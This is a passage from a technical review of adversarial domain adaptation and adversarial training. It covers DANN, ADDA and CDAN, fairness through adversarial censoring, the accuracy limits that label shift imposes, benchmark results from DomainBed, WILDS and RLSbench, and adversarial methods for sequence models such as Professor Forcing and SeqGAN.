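| MNIST → USPS | 75.2 | 77.1 | 89.4 |
| USPS → MNIST | 57.1 | 73.0 | 90.1 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 60.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 |

ADDA beat gradient reversal by 12 to 17 points on the two easier tasks. Its 2-point advantage on SVHN → MNIST is less convincing, because Tzeng and colleagues took gradient reversal's 73.9% accuracy from the DANN paper, where the network without adaptation scored only 54.9%. Gradient reversal improved on that network by 19 points, while ADDA improved on its own unadapted network by 16. ADDA changed both the encoders and the loss, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

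Separate encoders bring a new risk that the target encoder will match the overall distribution while mixing up the classes, because nothing in the second stage requires it to put cats where the source encoder puts cats. Starting from a copy of the source encoder makes this less likely, but only if that encoder already works fairly well on the target data.

A harder test, with 19 kinds of household object, used colour photographs as the source and depth images, which record distance instead of colour, as the target. ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, compared with 46.8% for a network trained on labelled depth images. Accuracy on counters rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but accuracy on pillows and nightstands fell, and three classes that the original network never recognised stayed at zero. The paper describes the overall figures as averages over classes, but its detailed results imply that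 the 46.8% is the share of all images classified correctly. If the 21.1% was calculated the same way, a classifier that always answered "chair" would have scored higher, because 25.4% of the test images showed chairs.

### Matching features together with predicted classes

In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this confusion of classes with a conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions as well as the features. If $f$ is the list of features and $g$ the list of class probabilities, the discriminator receives the product of each feature and each class probability, written $f \otimes g$.

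Multiplying the two lists, rather than placing them side by side, lets even a simple discriminator compare the domains class by class. Suppose the only feature equals −1 for cats and +1 for dogs in the source domain, and −3 and +3 in the target. Both domains have equal numbers of each animal, and the classifier labels all of them correctly with near certainty. The average feature is 0 and the average cat probability is one half in both domains, so a discriminator that compares only these averages finds no difference. But the average of the feature multiplied by the cat probability is about −0.5 in the source and −1.5 in the target.

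In principle, a discriminator of unlimited power would not need the predictions $g$ as an input alongside the features $f$. CDAN's classifier computes $g$ from $f$, so once the feature distributions match, the distributions of predictions match too. Adding $g$ helps because it makes differences between the domains easier for a limited discriminator to find. The benefit also depends on the predictions being right, because if the classifier labels target cats as dogs, CDAN compares them with source dogs.

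Long and colleagues therefore added a version that gives uncertain predictions less weight in the discriminator's loss. The weight is $1 + e^{-H(g)}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the class probabilities. With 31 classes, it ranges from about 1.03 when all classes are equally likely to 2 when one class has probability 1. This version also trains the classifier to make more confident predictions on target images, and part of its gain may come from this semi-supervised effect.

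The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all pairs of domains. Office-31 has three domains and 31 classes. Office-Home has four domains, ranging from clip art to photographs, and 65 classes. Every method used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| DANN | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| ADDA | 82.9 | – |
| CDAN | 86.6 | 63.8 |
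| CDAN with entropy weights | 87.7 | 65.8 |

Conditioning on the predicted classes added 4.4 points to DANN's accuracy on Office-31 and 6.2 on Office-Home. The larger gain came on the dataset with more classes, where there are more ways to match features to the wrong class. Placing features and predictions side by side instead of multiplying them did not work well, which supports the choice of multiplication. However, the researchers copied many of the competing results from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may account for part of CDAN's lead.

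Researchers still use CDAN. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings from different devices, where the domain classifier is trained to identify the device. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses the version with entropy weights, on the grounds that matching features alone can be insufficient when the data form several clusters. CDAN's continued use does not show that it beats a carefully tuned classifier trained without an adversary.

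### Removing a variable from a predictor

An adversary can also try to predict variables other than the domain. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used the same mechanism to hide gender or race. Deleting the gender column from a dataset isn't enough, because other columns, such as occupation, may reveal it. They trained an encoder to produce features from which one network could predict the label, another could reconstruct the input, and an adversary could not predict the protected variable.

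Discrimination can be measured as the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives a positive answer. If $\hat d$ is the divergence between the groups' features, discrimination is at most $\hat d/2$, because any classifier that treats the groups differently can also serve as an adversary. Suppose the best possible adversary guesses gender correctly 55% of the time, with both groups weighted equally. Then $\hat d/2 = 1 - 2 \times 0.45 = 0.1$, so no classifier of the same type that uses these features can have positive rates more than 10 percentage points apart. This bound has no unknown term like the $\beta$ in the bound on target error, but it requires the best adversary, and training may stop at a worse one.

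Edwards and Storkey predicted high incomes from census data while hiding gender, and hospital readmissions while hiding race. They compared their adversarial method with an earlier one that assigns people to clusters, trying 100 random settings of each on five splits of the data. They scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its discrimination. The adversarial method scored higher for every multiple they tried between 0 and 3, and significantly higher in the statistical sense for most of them.

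This kind of fairness can conflict with accuracy. If 30% of men and 10% of women in a dataset have high incomes, a perfect predictor has a discrimination of 20 percentage points, so removing the discrimination must introduce errors. The experiments therefore show a better compromise between fairness and accuracy, not that hiding a variable makes predictions more accurate.

In physics, independence from a variable can be useful for the prediction task itself. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, wanted a classifier whose output did not depend on a nuisance variable, an unknown condition that affects the measurements but isn't the object of study. Their adversary receives only the classifier's output and estimates a probability distribution over the nuisance variable. This also works for continuous variables, such as an uncertain energy scale,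 and not just for a choice between two domains. If $L_f$ is the classifier's loss and $L_r$ the adversary's, the classifier minimises

$$L_f - \lambda L_r$$

while the adversary minimises $L_r$. They proved that if some classifier is both optimal and independent of the nuisance variable, the ideal solution of this game at $\lambda = 1$ is such a classifier. Otherwise, $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for independence.

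One test of the method used simulated particle collisions. The classifier had to separate sprays of particles produced by W bosons, which could point to new physics, from much more common ordinary sprays. Other collisions at the same moment, known as pileup, add stray particles that make the two kinds harder to separate. If the classifier's response to ordinary sprays changes with pileup, physicists can't be sure how many of them it will mistake for W bosons, which makes a real signal harder to establish.

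Louppe and colleagues therefore required independence from pileup only for ordinary sprays, and measured how clearly a signal would stand out with this uncertainty included. The best score was about 7 without the adversary and 7.8 with $\lambda = 10$. At $\lambda = 500$ it fell because the classifier lost too much accuracy. A moderate adversarial weight made the classifier less accurate on individual sprays but more useful for detecting new particles.

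Physicists also use adversarial training to make a classifier's output independent of a quantity they can observe, but simpler methods such as moment decomposition may be sufficient, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). Using adversarial training to remove a variable can also make a predictor less robust if the variable's misleading correlation with the label changes at test time, according to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data gathered from several sources.

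## When does making domains indistinguishable lower accuracy?

DANN reduces the first two terms of the bound on target error, on the assumption that the third, $\beta$, stays small. $\beta$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on both domains. It depends on the features, so training can change it. It grows when alignment gives target examples of one class the same features as source examples of another. If a class is more common in one domain than in the other, perfect alignment makes some errors unavoidable.

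### Aligned features with every label wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5 and 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\beta = 0$.

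Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. At every feature value, a classifier that is right in one domain is wrong in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%. If it makes no mistakes on the source, it gets every target label wrong. The bound still holds, but $\beta$ has risen from 0 to 1, so it no longer limits the target error.

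A different extractor would have worked. It adds 1 to source inputs as before, but replaces each target input $x$ with $2 - x$, which reverses the order of the target inputs.

| Domain | Inputs with label 1 | Features after shifting the target | Features after reversing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Target | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

Both extractors align the domains perfectly and allow zero source error, so DANN's objective is the same for both, even though only one classifies the target domain correctly. Giving the discriminator the predicted classes, as CDAN does, doesn't help here, because the predictions match whenever the features do.

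Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces $\beta$ with the disagreement between the correct labelling rules of the two domains, $f_S$ and $f_T$:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\}$$

Here $d$ is a divergence similar to the one in the original bound. The last term is 1 after shifting the target and 0 after reversing it. It measures the problem more directly than $\beta$, but computing it requires target labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), written at the same time, gives more examples of such failures, one of which illustrates that adaptation is impossible unless the domains overlap or the designer makes some other assumption about them.

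### The limit set by class proportions

In Zhao and colleagues' example, half of each domain had label 1. Label shift, a difference between domains in how frequent each class is, creates a separate problem. Suppose that cats make up 50% of the source photographs and 90% of the target ones, and the rest show dogs. If the feature distributions match exactly, the classifier must answer "cat" equally often in both domains. Let $q$ be that share. The source error is then at least $|q - 0.5|$ and the target error at least $|0.9 - q|$, and for any $q$

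$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge |q - 0.5| + |0.9 - q| \ge 0.4$$

The two errors therefore sum to at least 40 points. With $q = 0.7$, each domain could have an error of 20%. But training on source labels pushes $q$ towards 0.5 and the source error towards zero, so nearly all of the 40 points end up in the target domain. A classifier that labelled every photograph "cat" would have a target error of only 10%.

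*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) proved this limit for two classes and zero source error. With more classes, the minimum sum of errors is the total variation distance between the class proportions. This distance is the sum of the differences in proportion over all classes that are more common in the source than in the target.

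Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, describe the conflict in terms of the domain classifier. In their example, 90% of source images show the digit 0 and 10% show a 1, while the target has the reverse proportions. Guessing the domain from the digit alone is right 90% of the time. If the features preserve the digit, the best domain classifier is therefore at least 90% accurate, but DANN trains the features to lower that accuracy to 50%.

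Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound, which also covers imperfect alignment. If $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features, then

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

whenever the labels of the two domains are at least as far apart as the features. The distance $d_{JS}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed here with base-2 logarithms so that it runs from 0 to 1. The proof has four steps:

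1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between source labels and target labels is at most the sum of three distances: from source labels to source predictions, from there to target predictions, and from there to target labels.
2. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions of the two domains can't be further apart than the features.
3. Within each domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.
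4. So $\sqrt{\epsilon_S} + \sqrt{\epsilon_T}$ is at least the difference in brackets, and squaring gives the bound.

For the cats and dogs, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the labels is about 0.147, so with perfect alignment the bound gives a minimum of only 7 points, although the true minimum is 40. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest. It gives zero in their example because the class proportions are equal. The bound also holds when each domain has its own feature extractor, so ADDA's separate encoders don't avoid the problem.

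*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. This is true of the ideal objective, but how much accuracy suffers depends on the size of the shift. If cats made up 55% of the target instead of 90%, the minimum error would be 5 points. DANN gained 24 points on MNIST-M, so it could lose 5 and still be well ahead of a network without adaptation.

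In experiments with MNIST, USPS and SVHN, Zhao and colleagues found that DANN's target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attributed the decline to the datasets' different class proportions, but ordinary overfitting to the source could also explain it. Their graphs show the network without adaptation only as a horizontal line, so we can't tell whether its accuracy also fell. On office photographs, Ganin and colleagues had found that target accuracy fell more steeply without the domain classifier than with it.

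### Covering the target instead of matching it

Wu and colleagues changed the objective so that label shift no longer forces errors. Instead of equal densities, they require only that the target density is nowhere more than $r$ times the source density:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le r \quad \text{for every feature value } z$$

With $r = 1$, the match is exact. A larger $r$ lets target examples concentrate in some regions, but only where the source also has labelled examples. The reverse ratio has no limit, so parts of the source may have no target examples near them. In the example with 50% and 90% cats, all target cats can occupy the same region as the source cats if $r$ is at least $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$.

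One of their versions needs only a small change to DANN. At each step, it sorts the source examples in the batch by how strongly the discriminator classifies them as target examples, and only the top $1/r$ enter the adversarial loss. With $r = 5$, the target has to match only the fifth of the source most similar to it.

Wu and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data with two classes, split 50/50 in the source and 10/90 in the target. Target accuracy was 89.4% without adaptation and 59.1% with DANN, just under the 60% limit for zero source error. All five relaxed versions reached at least 99.5% with $r = 5$. With $r = 1.5$, below the required 1.8, three of the five did badly or varied widely between runs. The other two still exceeded 97%, which is possible only if training did not fully enforce the constraint. Without label shift, DANN and all the relaxed versions exceeded 99%.

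They then used handwritten digits. The source always had all ten digits in equal proportions, while the target had either all ten or only five. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with the sorting version at $r = 5$ in the last column.

| Source → target | Target digits | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
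| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

When half the digits are missing from the target, exact alignment and zero source error would limit target accuracy to 50%. DANN scored 57.6% in one case, so its features can't have matched exactly. In three of the four cases with label shift, DANN scored 12 to 31 points lower than the unadapted network, and in the other it scored 7 points higher. With all ten digits present, it gained 12 and 32 points. Relaxed alignment beat the unadapted network every time, but it scored 6 points lower than DANN on USPS → MNIST without label shift. To use relaxed alignment, a developer has to choose $r$ without knowing the target's class proportions.

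Relaxed alignment doesn't rule out the swapped labels in Zhao and colleagues' example. Wu and colleagues proved that a swap can't happen under further assumptions. In their illustration, the source contains small and medium cats and dogs, and the target contains medium and large ones. A chain of gradually smaller dogs connects each large dog to a medium one that resembles a source example. If a slight change of input changes the feature extractor's output only slightly, the extractor can't move part of this chain across the gap between dogs and cats. These assumptions fail when the domains don't overlap at all, as with colour photographs and depth images, although people often use domain-adversarial training in such cases.

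### Estimating the target's class proportions

Li and colleagues kept exact matching but first corrected the source proportions. Their method, DATS, estimates each class's share of the target by comparing average features. Suppose the only feature averages −1 for source cats and +1 for source dogs, and its average over the whole target is −0.8. If each class has the same average in both domains, the target must contain 90% cats, because $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8$. The method then weights each source example in the domain classifier's loss by its class's share of the target divided by its share of the source. If the source is half cats and half dogs, cats get a weight of 1.8 and dogs 0.2. The weighted source is then 90% cats, like the target, so matching the two no longer forces errors.

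The method is partly circular because its estimate of the class proportions is reliable only if the features of each class already match across domains, and matching them properly depends on the estimate. DATS updates both the estimate and the features throughout training. In a test with fours and nines, its estimated proportions were within 5 percentage points of the true ones.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues randomly chose class proportions for four datasets of digits. They used each dataset in turn as the target and the other three as sources. The table shows target accuracy in per cent.

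| Target | No adaptation | ADDA | DANN | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7 | 84.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| MNIST-M | 57.3 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| USPS | 89.0 | 79.5 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| SVHN | 41.5 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 48.2 |

ADDA was worse than no adaptation on every target, and DANN made little difference except on SVHN. DATS also gives more weight to the sources most similar to the target, which may explain part of its advantage. When the task was to identify the stage of treatment from brain recordings of 22 children with autism, DATS reached 67.2%, compared with 63.8% for DANN and 62.1% without adaptation.

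*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (Imani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, which does not change the features. Labels often vary mainly along the few directions in which the features vary most, so the method penalises a linear classifier if its predictions on unlabelled target data vary along other directions. On pairs of MNIST and USPS digits, it was robust when one domain had unbalanced classes, while a domain-adversarial baseline was not.

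### A domain classifier at chance proves little

All these limits depend on how well the features match, which developers usually judge by the accuracy of the domain classifier used in training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this accuracy can be misleading. They trained a network to predict something such as a tweet's sentiment, and used gradient reversal to hide the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were predictions based on wording and location. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

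When the network predicted sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its features. The attacker had the same architecture and data as the adversary, but its accuracy was 56.0%. On tweets not used in adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. The table gives the attacker's percentage accuracy for encoders trained without and with the adversary.

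| Main task | Hidden attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed over half of the information about race in the sentiment task, measured as the attacker's accuracy above 50%, but only about a sixth of the information about gender. Some information probably remains because the encoder is trained against only the current adversary and keeps changing as that adversary learns, whereas the attacker trains on fixed features. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, higher adversarial weights and several adversaries at once, which helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

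Incomplete alignment is a serious failure for fairness, because features that let an attacker predict group membership correctly 56% of the time also let a later classifier discriminate by 12 percentage points. It is less clearly bad for domain adaptation, because it weakens the limit that label shift places on accuracy. In both cases, a developer should train a new classifier on the frozen features to measure how well they match.

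### Large comparisons with ordinary training

Most early tests compared a few methods on a few image datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a much larger comparison. It tests domain generalisation, in which the predictor learns from several labelled domains and must work on another from which it has seen no data, labelled or unlabelled. DANN is therefore trained here to make the training domains indistinguishable from one another.

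DomainBed covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They used three rules for choosing the best settings. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains, in per cent. Ordinary training pools the labelled domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

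| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | DANN | Class-conditional DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| One whole training domain at a time | 63.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| Labelled images from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.2 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. DANN did beat it on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, by 78.7% to 77.4% under the first rule. DANN's largest deficit, under the second rule, came mostly from two artificial digit datasets. Ordinary training also outperformed all earlier published results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and noted that other methods might gain as much from the same improvements.

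Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested DANN with unlabelled target data, the situation it was designed for. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from practical applications, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different countries. They chose settings using labelled examples from domains that were neither source nor target. DANN could be applied to six of the datasets. Higher scores are better in every row.

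| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | DANN | Best method using unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations | F1, % | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 |
| Land use in later years | Accuracy in worst region, % | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | Accuracy, % | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 |
| Wealth in new countries | Correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Activity of new molecules | Average precision, % | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
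| Reviews by new users | Accuracy for 10th-percentile user, % | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.9 |

DANN never beat ordinary training and was much worse on tumours, wealth and molecules. The other methods rarely helped either, with two clear successes. Noisy Student, which trains a new network on an earlier one's predicted labels, helped on land use. SwAV, which first learns features from unlabelled images without an adversary, helped on tumours.

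Label shift probably doesn't explain the result on tumours. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) used the same dataset and described its class proportions as differing little or not at all between domains. DANN may instead have matched the wrong classes or trained unstably. Its accuracy on tumours had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, though ordinary training's was also high, at 7.

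RLSbench tests label shift directly. Garg and colleagues took 56 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and resampled the targets to change their class proportions by varying amounts. This gave 560 pairs, on which they compared 13 methods in more than 30,000 training runs. With little or no label shift, adaptation was often more accurate than training with source labels alone. Under severe shift, every adaptation method tested on images except Noisy Student was less accurate than that baseline. These included methods based on predicted labels, so the problem is not specific to adversarial training.

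Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using the classifier's current predictions as labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's true class proportions, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's estimated proportion, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

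Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a photograph a probability of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". If 90% of target photographs show cats and the rest show dogs, multiplying each probability by its class's share gives 0.36 and 0.06. Dividing 0.36 by the sum of the two gives a corrected probability of 0.86 for "cat". The resampling removes the reason for mixing up classes during alignment, and the reweighting then restores the class proportions the classifier will encounter in use.

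Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shift, and changed it by less than half a point when there was none. They helped more than methods designed for label shift, including versions of DANN and CDAN that reweight the source during training. The estimates rely on each class looking the same in both domains, which was only roughly true of these datasets.

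### Choosing settings without target labels

A developer using DANN must choose an adversarial weight, a learning rate and a stopping point, but can't measure which values work best on the target domain without target labels. Source accuracy is a poor substitute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it kept rising while target accuracy fell, so using it to decide when to stop would have meant training for too long. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers who use labelled target data to choose settings could have trained on those labels instead, which often works better.

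The choice of data used to select settings can reverse the ranking of two methods. In DomainBed, IRM was one point less accurate than ordinary training when settings were selected using held-out images from the training domains, and slightly more accurate when they were selected using test-domain labels. Most of the change came from digits whose colour is a misleading clue to their label. On these digits, using test-domain labels raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, and ordinary training's from 52.0% to 58.5%. If a misleading clue works in the training domains, testing a model on images from those domains can't show that it relies on that clue.

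Tuning on target labels can also hide the harm from alignment. In the test with fours and nines, Li and colleagues used target labels to tune DANN's adversarial weight, which weakened the adversary enough to keep performance above chance. With a stronger adversary, performance collapsed, and a developer without target labels would have had no warning. In RLSbench, stopping training at the best target accuracy instead of the best source accuracy changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, as much as many of the differences between methods.

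Using target labels to choose settings was still common in 2025. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the accuracy reported for every method in its comparison is the best one according to the target labels. It also includes an additional test of its own method with settings chosen without those labels.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust a trained network during use. Choosing their settings with 100 labelled target examples usually gave an accuracy within 1% of the best achievable with all the target labels. The ranking of the methods also changed when the settings had to be chosen without labels. These methods were not domain-adversarial, but anyone who uses DANN can also choose its settings with a few labelled target examples.

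### Where adversarial alignment still helps

Adversarial alignment works best when the domains differ in appearance but have similar class proportions. In Wu and colleagues' test from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, DANN raised accuracy from 49.4% to 81.9% and beat all the relaxed versions. Sagawa and colleagues also found that DANN outperformed ordinary training on DomainNet, where models trained on labelled photographs had to recognise objects in sketches. A faulty implementation therefore probably doesn't explain their negative results on practical datasets.

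Adversarial alignment also doesn't need augmentation, which many competing methods rely on and which is hard to design for data such as medical or financial tables. In RLSbench, FixMatch with both corrections was the best method overall on images, while CDAN with both corrections was best on tables, which covered income prediction across US states and hospital readmission over time. On text, the best method was a classifier trained only on source labels, with its class probabilities reweighted. Augmentation is also poorly developed for molecules, yet DANN did far worse than ordinary training on the molecule data in WILDS.

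New benchmarks still include these methods. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognising emotions from phones and wearable sensors, uses DANN, CDAN and ADDA as baselines. It compares them with two methods that match feature statistics without an adversary, and uses the same type of small network for all five so that differences mainly reflect the adaptation method. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) extends such testing beyond classification to neural surrogates, networks that replace slow physical simulations.

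## Did adversarial training help models of text and action before large language models?

A model that writes text or controls a robot trains on histories that a person or an expert produced, but in use its own outputs become part of the history. An early mistake can lead to situations that the training data never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used discriminators to tackle this problem. In simulated robot control, a discriminator greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. For text, ordinary likelihood training did better than adversarial training once researchers compared the models fairly.

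### How errors compound

A language model usually splits the probability of a text into one factor per word:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Maximum likelihood training raises the probability of each word given the true preceding words, a procedure called teacher forcing. When generating text, the model conditions on its own previous words instead. Text researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the growth of mistakes it can cause is called compounding error.

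Suppose a car earns one point for each step it stays on the road. At every step it has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the road, and it can't get back. Over 100 steps it loses 4.9 points on average, and over 200 steps it loses 18.8. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many chances to go wrong and each mistake loses about twice as many points. If the car could return to the road after one step, it would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

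Scheduled sampling, an early remedy for text, sometimes replaces a true word in the input with the model's own choice but leaves the training target unchanged. If the true text is "I grew up in France and speak French" and the model replaces "France" with "Spain", it is still trained to predict "French". The method can therefore learn the wrong distribution even with unlimited data.

### Matching hidden states

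Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, used a discriminator instead. Their recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a list of hidden numbers, runs in two conditions. In one it reads true sequences, and in the other it reads its own output. The discriminator receives the sequence of hidden states $b$ and estimates the probability $D(b)$ that the network was reading true data. The network minimises

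$$-\mathbb{E}_{data}[\log P(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{own\ output}[\log D(b)]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary likelihood training. The right-hand term pushes the hidden states produced from the network's own output towards those produced from true data. This is the idea behind DANN, with generated and true data as the two domains. An optional third term also pushes the states from true data towards those from generated data.

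Lamb and colleagues ignored the discriminator's gradient whenever its accuracy was below 75%, since a poor discriminator could give the network a misleading gradient. They stopped updating the discriminator when its accuracy exceeded 99%.

The largest gains came on long sequences. One network learned handwriting from pieces of 50 pen movements, a few letters each, and then had to generate 1,000 movements. Volunteers preferred Professor Forcing's samples to teacher forcing's in 77% of 768 comparisons. Other networks learned to produce chanting from recordings 4,000 steps long. Listeners rated Professor Forcing 2.20 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 1.30 for teacher forcing, though they heard only five samples from each. Likelihood on held-out recordings also improved, so the better ratings probably didn't come from dropping some of the variety in the data.

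The method had only a slight effect on text. When the network predicted one character at a time, its validation score improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, but training took three times as long. Lamb and colleagues found no difference when the network predicted whole words, or on speech sequences shorter than 100 steps. This fits the compounding explanation, since errors have less time to build up in short sequences.

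### Using the discriminator's score as a reward

Professor Forcing trains the generator through its hidden states. A discriminator that takes the generated words as input can't pass its gradient back to the generator, because slightly raising the probability of "cat" doesn't change a "cat" that has already been sampled, or its score.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, treated writing as reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the discriminator's score for the finished text is the reward. A finished text gets only one score, so the method also has to work out how much each word contributed:

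1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood, then train the discriminator to separate its output from real text.
2. Generate a text. At each word, let the generator complete the text several times from that point, and average the discriminator's scores. This average, $Q$, estimates the value of choosing that word.
3. Change the generator's parameters $\theta$ in the direction
$$\sum_{t} Q(y_{1:t-1}, y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$$
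4. Train the discriminator on new output, and return to step 2.

The direction in step 3 is right on average but noisy. If texts with "cat" score 0.2 and texts with "dog" score 0.5, sampling "cat" still makes "cat" more likely, because its score is positive. The larger increases from sampling "dog" outweigh this only over many samples.

Yu and colleagues generated the "real" sequences with a randomly initialised network, the oracle, so that they could measure quality exactly. They scored each model's sequences by their average negative log-likelihood under the oracle, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 8.99 for scheduled sampling. In a separate test on Chinese poems, 70 experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be written by a person, compared with 42% of those from the likelihood-trained model and 60% of the real ones.

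Learning was stable when the generator was updated only once before the discriminator was retrained. With many generator updates for each discriminator update, the discriminator could not keep up with the generator and its rewards became misleading.

### Quality and variety at different temperatures

The oracle score has a serious flaw, because a generator can do extremely well by repeating one very probable sequence. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters by changing the sampling temperature $\alpha$, which needs no further training. A language model computes a raw score for each word, and the scores are divided by $\alpha$ before the softmax. The model's choices become more predictable when $\alpha$ is below 1 and less predictable when it is above 1. For example, if two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $\alpha = 1$,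 they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $\alpha = 2$.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL, the best GAN in the comparison | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 4.58 |

A likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.4 beat every GAN on the measure used to evaluate the GANs. The best score came at a temperature of 0.001, where the model produces practically the same sequence every time, so the measure can't identify the better model.

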